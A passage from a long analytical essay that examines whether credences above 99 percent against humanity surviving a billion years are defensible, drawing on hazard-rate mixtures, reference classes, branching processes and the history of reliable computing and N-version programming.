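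Christiano replied that his reluctance to go above 99 percent had nothing to do with the unit used to express probabilities. AGB then imagined a world that uses millionths. He asked whether Christiano would warn people there against going above 999,999 because a million is getting to be a big number, and if not, what calculation would make him stop at 990,000.

In August 2021 the forecaster Linch estimated that when a fairly good forecaster thinks about a new, well-defined question for some time and becomes utterly confident of the answer, the answer is wrong between 0.1 and 5 percent of the time. He puts his own rate slightly under 1 percent, including the times he overlooks a "not" in the question or misunderstands the source of the data. Changing the unit doesn't change the error rate, so people in AGB's imaginary world who kept records would find that they were wrong about 10,000 times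 in a million, and would learn not to give credences above about 990,000 in a million.

This is a good answer to the question about units, but it doesn't justify 99 percent in particular. Under Linch's range, the ceiling could be anywhere from 95 to 99.9 percent, and he notes that the record of Tetlock's political experts would suggest staying between 10 and 90 percent. He calls the argument weak and makes exceptions to it himself, assigning a probability below 0.1 percent to nuclear war or climate change directly causing human extinction this century.

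An error rate also doesn't determine what to believe when an argument is wrong. Suppose AGB's argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. If humanity would have an even chance of lasting a billion years in that case, the overall chance is about 0.5 percent. If it would have only a one-in-a-million chance, the overall chance stays at about 1 in 100,000. Ord and colleagues had the same difficulty with the safety reports for colliders.

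There is some evidence for AGB's suspicion. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of its survey and added a list of examples, American graduates gave far smaller estimates of extinction risk. According to the institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Asking about survival for a billion years could therefore inflate the answer. But some people do go below 1 percent. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that some participants in the institute's tournament, most of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero in each of four categories of extinction risk.

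### Multiplying the years together

AGB also argued that long conjunctions are improbable. Thirty heads in a row is one example, and survival for a billion years seems to be another, since humanity has to survive the first year, and the second, and so on.

Christiano pointed out that "humanity goes extinct next year" is a long conjunction too, because it requires every person to die. If each of eight billion people independently had a 1 percent chance of dying next year, the chance that all of them would die would have about 16 billion zeros after the decimal point. That number is useless as an estimate of extinction risk, because a single disaster could kill everyone. The deaths would then have a common cause, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. Similarly, a very stable civilization would be a common cause of survival in each of a billion years. Christiano concluded that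 people have to estimate the probability of the common causes directly.

This is right about conjunctions in general, but AGB did not assume that the years were independent. Each of AGB's probabilities is conditional on humanity having survived until then, so multiplying them is valid even if the years are not independent. The weak point is the probability of one half at every step, which the number of steps does not justify.

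AGB also had a rejoinder that holds even if survival in different periods depends on common causes. A billion years is a million periods of 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving them all is the product of a million conditional probabilities. If each were 99.99 percent, the product would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. So nobody can keep every credence between 0.01 and 99.99 percent, because either the product is extremely small or some of the conditional probabilities are extremely close to 1. The table shows how low the average risk has to be for several overall chances of survival.

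| Chance of lasting a billion years | Average risk of extinction per 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 10 percent | 1 in 430,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 217,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 87,000 |

The probability of survival in the top row is 50,000 times that in the bottom row, but the average risks per millennium differ by a factor of only about 17. Someone who accepts either row is more than 99.998 percent sure, on average, that humanity will get through a given millennium if it has survived until then.

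AGB suggested a charitable reading of Christiano, in which a common cause leads to extreme confidence in the individual probabilities being multiplied, but not in their product. AGB found this plausible because a humanity that had already survived 500,000 millennia should have excellent odds of surviving the next one, much as people are rightly very confident that they will not die in the next second.

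### A coin from someone's pocket

Max Daniel, another participant in the discussion, used AGB's own example to show how a common cause can change the answer. Someone takes a coin out of their pocket and asks how likely it is to land heads 30 times in a row. For a fair coin the answer is about one in a billion. But the coin may not be fair. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has two heads, the probability of 30 heads is

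0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (1/2)³⁰ ≈ 0.001

This is about a million times the figure for a fair coin, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a trick. The one-in-a-billion figure would be roughly right only for someone who gave the trick a probability well below one in a billion. Daniel thinks a person could defend being 99 or even 99.99 percent sure that a stranger's coin is fair, but not 99.9999999 percent sure.

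The possibility of a trick coin makes no such difference to a jumbled sequence of 30 heads and tails written down in advance. The probability of that sequence stays at about one in a billion, because a two-headed coin could never produce it and no other ordinary trick coin makes it likely. So AGB is right that everyone must hold extreme credences about some conjunctions, while Christiano is right that a claim doesn't require an extreme credence just because it is a conjunction. Christiano makes a similar distinction when he says that very small probabilities are unsurprising for complex statements but much rarer for simple ones. "All heads" is a simple pattern that a single cause could easily produce, and so is "humanity survives every year".

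The flips are also evidence about the coin. After ten heads in a row, the odds that it has two heads are about even. After thirty, they are about a million to one in favor, and the observer should be 99.99995 percent sure that the next flip will be heads, a confidence nobody could have justified before the first flip.

### Mixing hazard rates

Uncertainty about the hazard rate affects the chance of long survival the same way uncertainty about a coin's bias affects the chance of a long run of heads. Economists met this problem when deciding how much weight to give costs and benefits that lie centuries ahead. They usually reduce the value of a future dollar by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for each year of delay. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that when the right rate is uncertain, one should average the discount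 factors (what a dollar at some future date is worth today under each rate) rather than the rates themselves. Under a high rate, a distant dollar is worth almost nothing today, so the lowest rate eventually accounts for nearly all of the average.

Survival follows the same formula, because a constant hazard rate *λ* reduces the chance of surviving *t* years to e^(−*λt*), just as an interest rate reduces the value of a dollar. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, brought the two subjects together by considering rewards that may never arrive. An animal that stores food, for instance, may lose it to a thief. At a known and constant risk of loss, the value of the reward falls exponentially with the delay. When the rate is uncertain, the possible rates have to be weighted by their probabilities, and *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in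 Psychiatric Disorders* gives Sozou's condition for one especially simple curve:

∫ *f*(*λ*) e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = 1/(1 + *kt*)

Here *f* describes how a person's credence is spread over the possible hazard rates. The condition holds if *f* is an exponential curve with an average of *k*. If *k* is 1 in 10,000 a year and *t* counts the years from now, the right-hand side is exactly AGB's doubling rule, so the rule is already a mixture of hazard rates. In that mixture, the credence that the rate is below one in a billion a year is 1 in 100,000, the same as humanity's chance of lasting a billion years.

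A cruder mixture gives a very different result. Suppose a person is 99 percent sure that humanity has an even chance of extinction every 10,000 years, and gives 1 percent to a rate of one in a billion a year. The chance of surviving a billion years is then

0.99 × (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ + 0.01 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4 percent. The first part contributes practically nothing. This person is more pessimistic than the doubling rule about the next 100,000 years, giving humanity a 1.1 percent chance of surviving them instead of 9.1 percent, yet puts survival for a billion years at almost 400 times AGB's figure. If they had averaged the two hazard rates first, they would have got a probability with almost 30,000 zeros after the decimal point.

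The mixture also explains the similar estimates that AGB found eerie. It gives humanity a 1 percent chance of lasting a million years and a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a billion, because a civilization that survives the first million years almost certainly has the low rate. Under the doubling rule, the two chances differ by a factor of about a thousand. Someone who gives similar estimates for a million and a billion years may therefore have a coherent view, or may not have thought about the numbers.

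Humanity's survival changes the weights in the mixture, just as a run of heads changes the odds on the coin. Every 10,000 years of survival doubles the odds in favour of the low rate.

| Further years survived | Credence in the low rate | Chance of surviving the next 1,000 years | Chance of surviving another billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 93.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 50,000 | 24 percent | 94.9 percent | 9 percent |
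| 100,000 | 91 percent | 99.4 percent | 34 percent |
| 200,000 | 99.99 percent | 99.9993 percent | 37 percent |
| 500 million | practically 100 percent | 99.9999 percent | 37 percent |

If humanity survives for 500 million years, the odds in favour of the low rate will be more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 1. People living then would have enough evidence to be 99.9999 percent sure that humanity would survive the next millennium. Someone today can accept this without being at all confident that humanity will last that long.

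Daniel agreed with AGB that probability theory does not forbid extreme credences. He thought that extreme confidence in a model is often harder to justify than an extreme probability within one, and that combining models can produce credences that look odd if you assume any one of them is true. In the mixture, for example, humanity is practically certain to die out within a million years at the high rate, but has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving that long at the low rate. The combined figure of 1 percent matches neither.

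### How much the small allowance can carry

Almost all of the 0.4 percent comes from the 1 percent allowance, so cutting the allowance to 0.1 percent cuts the result to 0.04 percent. Raising the low rate from one in a billion to one in 100 million a year lowers the result much further, to about 1 in 2 million, which is below AGB's figure.

The low annual risk also has to last. Weitzman's result weakens if interest rates tend to return to a known average, and *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) finds that uncertainty lowers the discount rate for the distant future when rates are persistent. Suppose a very safe civilization has a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing whatever makes it safe. It will stay safe for about a million years on average, and its chance of staying safe for a billion years is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The 1 percent must therefore be a credence that the risk stays near one in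 a billion a year for the whole billion years, after accounting for every possible relapse.

Even after allowing for the low rate, this person is 99.6 percent sure that humanity will not last a billion years. The allowance undermines AGB's 99.999 percent, but it doesn't show that a credence above 99 percent is unreasonable. To show that, the credence in the low rate would have to be at least 2.7 percent, or the rate itself would have to be even lower. Christiano went much further, giving humanity about a 50 percent chance of lasting a billion years even if it never left the Earth, though he could imagine someone arguing him down to a quarter or an eighth. Daniel was more cautious. He was about 90 percent confident that his credence in a billion-year future for "information-based civilization" would stay above 0.1 percent over the next ten years, but he would distrust anyone who said that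 no evidence could bring theirs below 40 percent.

Daniel defends giving the low rate as much as 1 percent on the grounds that a very long future seems compatible with fundamental physics and with plausible theories of technology, economics and culture. He gives a much lower credence to a collider destroying the Earth, because believing that would mean revising physics itself. This explains why the two cases differ, but very improbable events can also be compatible with physics, such as a particular lottery ticket winning. The case for 1 percent therefore has to include some reason to think that people could build a civilization that safe and would keep it going. Christiano's reasons depend on whether every serious risk can be reduced.

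### Civilization, the species or life

Christiano also objected to the reference class, because AGB's rule starts from the age of civilization. Starting from the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* raises the chance of another billion years from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. For life on Earth, which is more than three billion years old, the same rule gives at least a 75 percent chance of lasting another billion. Christiano asks people who say that anything plausible should happen in a billion years why life survived the last billion.

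A person who is unsure which reference class to use can average the results. Putting 99 percent of the weight on civilization and 1 percent on life gives about 0.75 percent. For the average to stay near 1 in 100,000, the weight on life has to be less than about 1 in 75,000. This example supports Christiano's general point that a very confident estimate also requires very high confidence in the method of estimation. AGB had not considered intelligent life as a reference class, and said that this was probably the part of the conversation most likely to change their thinking.

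But life has survived by replacing nearly all of its species. Daniel pointed out that people may not care about the survival of just any self-maintaining system, since social insects would count as one. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested a narrower class, the major new forms of organization in evolution. These include life, multicellular life and sexual selection, which have all persisted since they began. If information-based civilization is the next in this series, it might persist too, though perhaps without anything recognizably human in it.

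After only three successes, someone who began with no idea of the success rate would be 80 percent sure of a fourth, by the same rule that gives 92 percent after ten. There may also have been failures that left no trace. Daniel imagines a new form of reproduction that appeared two billion years ago and died out after 1,000 years, followed by several others that did the same. He guesses that biologists know enough to rule out a very large number of such failures, but he isn't sure. Jonas Vollmer replied that many failures would also mean many attempts, which would make it more likely that some information-based civilization eventually emerges. That would reassure only people who would value a successor with no connection to humanity.

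Another reply to Christiano is that a billion years, though short for life, is long for a civilization that changes within decades. Christiano answers that today's pace of change is exceptional. Rapid change has mostly gone together with rapid growth, which he expects to end soon, so he thinks change will more likely than not slow down again. If he is right, the recent past is a poor guide to the next billion years. But a civilization could keep changing quickly after it stops growing, and even if change does slow, the civilization has to survive the fast period first.

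### A population that outgrows its risks

Cotton-Barratt also described a model in which a population can face some risk of extinction in every generation and still have a good chance of surviving forever. In a branching process, each individual independently leaves a random number of offspring. Suppose that the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with an average of 1.1. Let *q* be the probability that the descendants of a single founder eventually die out. They die out only if the line of every child does, which leads to the equation

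*q* = e^(1.1(*q* − 1))

The solution below 1 is *q* ≈ 0.82, so a single founder's line has an 18 percent chance of lasting forever. Of the lines that fail, about nine in ten do so in the first ten generations. If 100 founders start independent lines, the population dies out only if every line fails. The probability of that is *q* to the power of 100, or about 4 in a billion using the unrounded value of *q*.

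Surviving forever means surviving through infinitely many generations, none of which is certain to survive. The probability of this is still almost 1 here, because the risk falls fast enough as the population grows for the total risk over all generations to stay finite. The doubling rule's hazard rate of 1/*t* falls too slowly for that. If the risk started at the same 1 in 10,000 a year but fell with the square of civilization's age, so that it dropped to a quarter whenever the age doubled, civilization would have a 37 percent chance of lasting forever. The chance of a long future therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls, which cannot be worked out from the number of years alone.

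Cotton-Barratt calls the model clearly too optimistic because it leaves out crises that strike everyone at once. Suppose each generation lasts 25 years, so that a billion years contain 40 million generations. If each generation also faced a one-in-a-million chance of a crisis that killed the whole population, the chance of avoiding such a crisis for a billion years would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, however large the population had become. For that chance to reach 37 percent, the risk would have to fall to 1 in 40 million per generation, or one in a billion per year.

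Settling space could help in the same way as having more founders, provided that the settlements fail independently. Christiano thinks they would, and he considers it much more reasonable to put the probability that such settlement is feasible above 50 percent than below 10 percent. Distance would not protect neighbouring settlements from vacuum decay, but known natural dangers of that kind seem rare enough for humanity to last a billion years. Even at the upper limit that Tegmark and Bostrom calculated, one event in 1.1 billion years, humanity would have a 40 percent chance of avoiding one for that long. Cotton-Barratt finds it harder to put an upper limit on the risk of crises that a civilization creates for itself. He can imagine political systems stable enough to prevent them, though some might be horrific to live under.

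## Whether some extinction risk cannot be reduced

Christiano gives humanity even odds of lasting a billion years because he expects that a civilization could reduce every serious extinction risk to almost nothing. He asked AGB whether the objection was that nobody could cut the risk of an engineered pandemic killing everyone to less than one in a billion a year, or that another risk would turn up later that was much harder to reduce. He found it easy to imagine a society that had dealt with today's risks, and saw no reason to be 90 percent sure that a harder one would follow.

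The dispute is between two general claims:

- **Some risk defeats every strategy.** There is a risk *r* such that, for every strategy *s*, *s* fails against *r*.
- **Every risk yields to some strategy.** For every risk *r* there is a strategy *s* that works against *r*.

A strategy is anything a capable civilization could do, and it works against a risk if the risk that remains is no longer substantial. Even an annual risk of one in a billion is substantial over a billion years. Either there is some extinction risk that no strategy works against, or for every extinction risk there is a strategy that works. Exactly one of these claims is true, so a person's credences in them have to add up to 100 percent.

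The claim that every extinction risk can be reduced and the claim that some risk cannot be reduced both look improbable to someone who considers only the long conjunction in each. The first requires success against pandemics, nuclear war and every other risk, though any strategy that works against a given risk is enough. The second requires vaccines, isolation and everything else anyone could try to fail, though only against a single risk. Christiano called this a stalemate and thought it "plenty to justify uncertainty".

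### Twenty strategies and ten risks

Suppose that there are *m* risks and *n* strategies against each, and that every strategy has an independent chance *p* of working. The probability that every risk yields to at least one strategy is then

[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]ᵐ

If 20 strategies each have a 15 percent chance of working against a given risk, the probability that at least one works is 96 percent. For ten such risks, the probability that at least one strategy works against each is 67 percent. Different starting numbers give very different results.

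| Strategies against each risk | 1 risk | 10 risks | 100 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 percent | 11 percent | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 96 percent | 67 percent | 2 percent |
| 40 | 99.8 percent | 98.5 percent | 86 percent |

Extra strategies have a larger effect than extra risks. Once failure is unlikely, adding about 14 strategies against each risk offsets a tenfold increase in the number of risks. This seems to favour Christiano's position only if the strategies succeed or fail independently, which they probably don't.

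Suppose that every strategy requires lasting international cooperation, which has an 80 percent chance of happening, and that each strategy still has a 15 percent chance of working overall. The chance that at least one of 20 strategies works against a given risk falls from 96 to 79 percent, and adding more strategies cannot raise it above 80 percent. If ten risks depend on the same cooperation, the chance that at least one strategy works against each of them is 68 percent, about the same as before, because cooperation succeeds or fails for all ten at once. If each risk requires separate cooperation, the chance is 9 percent.

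The lists are also incomplete. Ten more risks like the first ten would lower the original 67 percent to 45 percent. If people also found 20 more strategies against each of the 20 risks, the figure would rise to 97 percent. Nobody knows how many risks or strategies are missing.

Christiano also needs slightly more than the claim that every risk can be reduced by some strategy, because a single civilization has to use all those strategies at once. Strict surveillance might prevent engineered pandemics but make tyranny easier. Distant settlements might survive a disaster on Earth but find it harder to keep the peace with each other. Christiano asks whether there is any way to build a very stable civilization, which would require one plan that works against every risk. The claim that such a plan exists and its denial, that every plan fails against some risk, also combine an "all" with a "some",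 so the stalemate remains.

### Whether claims of existence have to be proved

A familiar maxim holds that whoever says something exists must prove it. This does not break the stalemate, because it places a burden on both sides. People who believe in an irreducible risk say that such a risk exists, and their opponents say that a working strategy exists for every risk.

The best-known illustration of the maxim is Bertrand Russell's teapot. In 1952 Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could disprove the claim, but nobody would have to take it seriously. The teapot is improbable because people make teapots and nobody is known to have launched one. The claim that an undiscovered asteroid crosses the same region also asserts that something exists, but it is almost certainly true. So people dismiss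 the teapot because its prior probability is low, not because the claim asserts that something exists.

Psychologists have reached a similar conclusion about the argument from ignorance, in which people infer that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Textbooks call this a fallacy, but *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The drug argument can be good if researchers have tested the drug properly.

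Their analysis also applies to a search for irreducible risks. Let *h* be the prior probability that there is such a risk, *n* the chance that the search would identify it if it existed, and *l* the chance that the search would correctly report nothing if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there is no such risk after an unsuccessful search is

*l*(1 − *h*) / [*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*]

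Suppose the search never raises a false alarm, so that *l* is 1, and the prior credence that no such risk exists is 50 percent. If a search that would catch half of such risks finds none, the credence rises to 67 percent. If a search that would catch 90 percent of them finds none, the credence rises to 91 percent. To raise it to 99 percent, a search that finds none must be one that would catch about 99 percent of them.

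Failing to identify an irreducible extinction risk is weak evidence that none exists. People can discover a risk without being able to tell that no strategy would reduce it, since they would have to rule out strategies that nobody has thought of. If an irreducible risk exists, it might already be on today's lists of risks without anyone knowing that it is irreducible.

Hahn and colleagues call the completeness of the information "epistemic closure". If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield, passengers can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. If Smith hasn't told the organizer of a picnic that he isn't coming, the strength of the inference that he is coming depends on how many people have replied. In one of their experiments, 72 students rated how convincing such arguments were, from 0 to 10. Arguments of the same form as the one about ghosts averaged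 3.4, but those that relied on a library catalogue averaged 6.2. The ratings measure only what people find convincing, but the students seem to have been right to trust a catalogue more. Lists of extinction risks are much less complete than a timetable.

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" goes too far in the other direction. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), compares how probable an unsuccessful search is under each hypothesis, with missing fossils as his main example. The slogan is right if nobody has looked, but a failed search counts against a hypothesis, though perhaps only slightly, if success would have supported it. If a search has a 1 percent chance of finding something that exists, failure gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.01 against its existence.

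Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that scientists who study the distant past treat a lack of evidence as evidence of absence even when they had little hope of finding any evidence. Brewer thinks this is legitimate because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. By the same reasoning, researchers could assume for now that every extinction risk can be reduced and see where the assumption fails. Such a working assumption doesn't have to be probable, so adopting one doesn't justify near certainty.

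The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence equally supported others they hadn't thought of, including theories that later scientists came to accept. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and takes many of his examples from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Lists of threats and defenses can be incomplete in the same way. In 1900, a list of threats to humanity would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and a list of defenses would have left out antibiotics and any way of deflecting an asteroid. Stanford's argument makes it hard to be 99 percent sure either that some extinction risk cannot be reduced or that all of it can, and it doesn't show whether we are missing more threats or more defenses.

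### What each side owes

The stalemate is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't establish a credence of 50 percent. In the table above, the probability that every risk can be reduced ranges from almost zero to more than 99 percent, depending on guesses about the number of risks and strategies. Someone who says 50 percent still has to explain why those guesses should give a probability near the middle of that range.

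If both start from even odds, a pessimist who gives a 10 percent chance that a stable civilization is possible needs as much evidence as an optimist who gives 90 percent, and the same is true of 1 and 99 percent. Christiano's principle therefore applies equally to both, and it doesn't settle which of them must argue first. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that courts need a threshold because they have to reach a decision, while people in a discussion often only want to raise or lower someone's degree of belief. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that legal ideas about the burden of proof are still useful outside court. Those ideas might help two people decide who should speak next, but not what to believe about irreducible risks.

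Christiano separates whether a very stable civilization is possible from whether people will try to build one. A credence of about 70 percent in the first, and the same in the second if the first is true, gives roughly the even odds he assigns to civilization lasting a billion years. To reach the 1 in 100,000 that AGB derived from the doubling rule, both credences would have to be about 0.3 percent, or one of them even lower. But AGB can be pessimistic without identifying a risk that can't be reduced, since people may never try to build such a civilization, or may give up.

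### The candidates

Vacuum decay is the clearest candidate for a risk that no strategy could reduce. It would spread at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive ahead of it, and no known material or machine could stop it. The expansion of space might eventually carry some settlements out of its reach, but not within the next billion years. If vacuum decay is frequent enough, it would be a hard-to-reduce risk.

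How often a catastrophe occurs matters as much as the lack of a defence against it. If vacuum decay were 100 times rarer than Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit, humanity's chance of avoiding it for a billion years would be 99 percent instead of 40. So someone could be certain that nothing can be done about vacuum decay and still be nearly certain that it won't end humanity in that time. Cotton-Barratt thinks unavoidable crises from outside civilization may well be very rare, but adds that risks nobody has observed or understood could make them more common.

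His other example is a gamma-ray burst, an explosion in space that sends out intense radiation in narrow beams. A nearby burst could badly damage the Earth's atmosphere. Cotton-Barratt counts this as a danger only while humanity stays in one neighbourhood, because widely scattered settlements would not all be in the same beam. Unlike vacuum decay, gamma-ray bursts therefore have an obvious defence, which is to spread out, though nobody can do that yet.

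Political instability is harder to assess because it could weaken the defences against every other risk. A government that collapses may stop watching for asteroids and lose control of its weapons, so these defences would fail together. Cotton-Barratt finds it "sort of plausible" that some extremely stable political systems would also be good to live under. But if the only stable ones were horrific, adopting one would prevent extinction but cause another existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

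AGB described himself as much more cynical than Christiano about people's willingness and ability to try consistently to reduce the risk over a very long time. He said he would once have given humanity less than a 50 percent chance of reaching 2150. He cited a survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication in which 39 percent of respondents thought global warming had at least an even chance of ending the human race. He thought society was almost certainly not doing enough about global warming even so, and he had little hope that it would deal with threats that seemed less than 10 percent likely.

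AGB called this a gut response, and a single case of neglect can't show much about the next million years. People have also completed some long efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox. But keeping the yearly risk at one in a billion requires extraordinary persistence. If people neglected their defences once in 10,000 years on average, each lapse would have to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. So lapses have to be either far rarer than that or almost always survivable.

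Christiano thinks it is possible to describe particular, "kind of crazy" civilizations that would face almost no risk. These are his most concrete proposals, and they would not depend on people's willpower. He argues that life shows machinery can stay reliable for billions of years, that anyone who can build any reliable machinery can build computers, and that it is easy to write programs that seem morally relevant and would keep running indefinitely. He admits that any particular future is improbable, but he finds such scenarios about as plausible as extinction this century from causes other than AI. They answer AGB's doubt about persistence only if the machinery can also defend itself, and only for people who would count such programs as successors worth having.

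### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

Christiano calls an analogy with computers his most important argument. He imagines that nobody yet knows whether a computer could carry out trillions of operations without an error that spoils the final result. A sceptic could argue that a single error can easily cascade and change the answer. Precautions can reduce the risk, but every computer built so far has had a fairly high error rate, so the sceptic sees no reason to expect anyone to get it below one in a trillion. The sceptic could add that the problem seems to be getting worse, because bigger computers have more parts that can fail, including the parts that correct errors.

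The sceptic would have been wrong, and Christiano thinks the mistake was avoidable. In his view, it would have been unwise to assign a very low probability of success even before looking at the engineering details, because the space of possible designs was large and people were going to search it for one that worked. He anticipates the objection that he chose computers with hindsight, and asks which reference class makes highly reliable computers the exception. One answer is perpetual motion machines, which people also tried very hard to build, but physics rules those out, and nobody has found a similar law against stable civilizations.

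Christiano believes that people seriously debated the question in the early twentieth century, though that date is probably a little early. The best-known analysis is von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 that was published in 1956. He assumed that each part of a machine gives the wrong output with a small probability ε, independently of the others. Without correction, errors accumulate until the output is worthless. A memory cell with a 1 percent chance of flipping by mistake in each cycle is right only 57 percent of the time after 100 cycles, barely better than a coin toss.

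One remedy is to build three copies of the machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the part that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With η at 1 percent and a perfect vote counter, this is about 0.03 percent, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than 30. But a machine with a single output can never be more reliable than its last part. If the vote counter also fails 1 percent of the time, the result is wrong 1.03 percent of the time, slightly more often than with a single copy.

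Von Neumann got around this by never relying on a single last part. He replaced every wire with a bundle of *N* wires and every part with many copies. If at least 93 percent of the wires in a bundle are active, it means yes, and if at most 7 percent are, it means no. After each operation, another layer of parts shuffles the wires and recombines them, which brings a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity. This works only if the parts fail less than about 1.07 percent of the time. Above that, the risk of a malfunction stays above a fixed level however large the bundles are. Below it, reliability improves very quickly with size. For parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, the 2010 edition of the lectures recalculates the results from his formula:

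| Wires in each bundle | Probability that an operation malfunctions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 percent |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of every part to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of his day. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that he was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, whom von Neumann thanks in the lectures, had attempted a more ambitious version. He says in an interview for Web of Stories that he tried to prove a reliable computer could be made from parts that are right barely more than half the time.

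Engineers made modern computers reliable mostly by inventing far better parts, not by copying every part thousands of times. They use error correction where it takes little extra hardware, as in memory. This supports Christiano's argument, because engineers succeeded with a different solution from the one von Neumann had proved could work. Someone who had looked only at how many parts von Neumann's design needed would have been too pessimistic about building reliable computers.

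### Programs that fail together

Von Neumann's proof depends on the parts failing independently. He said it would be much more realistic to let failures depend on each other and on the state of the machine, but he did not attempt that calculation. Independence may be a reasonable approximation for parts that wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the success of redundancy in hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software, where failures come from design mistakes.

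Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two American universities had written without consulting each other. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on the same million cases.

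Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as less experienced students. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone,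 so that people working separately make the same errors.

Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem, and they claimed only that voting is less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

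In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Programs shared failures even when they came from different companies' agents or were written in different languages.

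Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed on 131, about a third as many. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed on about 0.3 cases on average, less than a thousandth as many as a single program. Voting helped most against unusual mistakes. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases, and the worst group of three failed on 419.

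When the required reliability is extremely high, testing can't confirm the assumption of independence, just as it can't confirm that a single program is reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli find the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### From computers to a civilization

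The analogy is strongest against the argument that safety is impossible because failures are common today. The parts of von Neumann's machine fail often, but if their failure rate is below the threshold, the whole machine can run for as long as its designer likes. If settlements or institutions can fail separately and the others can repair the damage, a civilization could likewise outlast all its parts. Gács (1986), a later paper on reliable computation, notes that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it. A civilization would also need constant upkeep, and it would probably lose its defences if it forgot why it had built them.

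But a civilization's worst failures are likely to resemble shared programming mistakes more than worn-out vacuum tubes. Its settlements may use the same technology, trust the same scientific theories and copy each other's laws. If all of them misjudge the danger of some new experiment, having a thousand settlements instead of ten won't help much. Whoever checks that the safeguards work, the counterpart of von Neumann's vote counter, is part of the same civilization and may share its mistakes. People can also look for the weakest safeguard and attack it on purpose.

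Computer engineers could also learn from failure. They built machines that broke down, found out why, and built better ones. A civilization can learn this way from disasters that leave survivors, but not from extinction. Its defences against the worst risks have to work the first time, and in both experiments some programs passed 200 tests and still contained faults. For these reasons, a stable civilization deserves a lower credence than reliable computers did before anyone had built them. But these reasons do not justify a credence as low as 1 percent, because people can also find and correct shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson corrected all 45 faults they detected.

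## Whether we live at the most influential time in history

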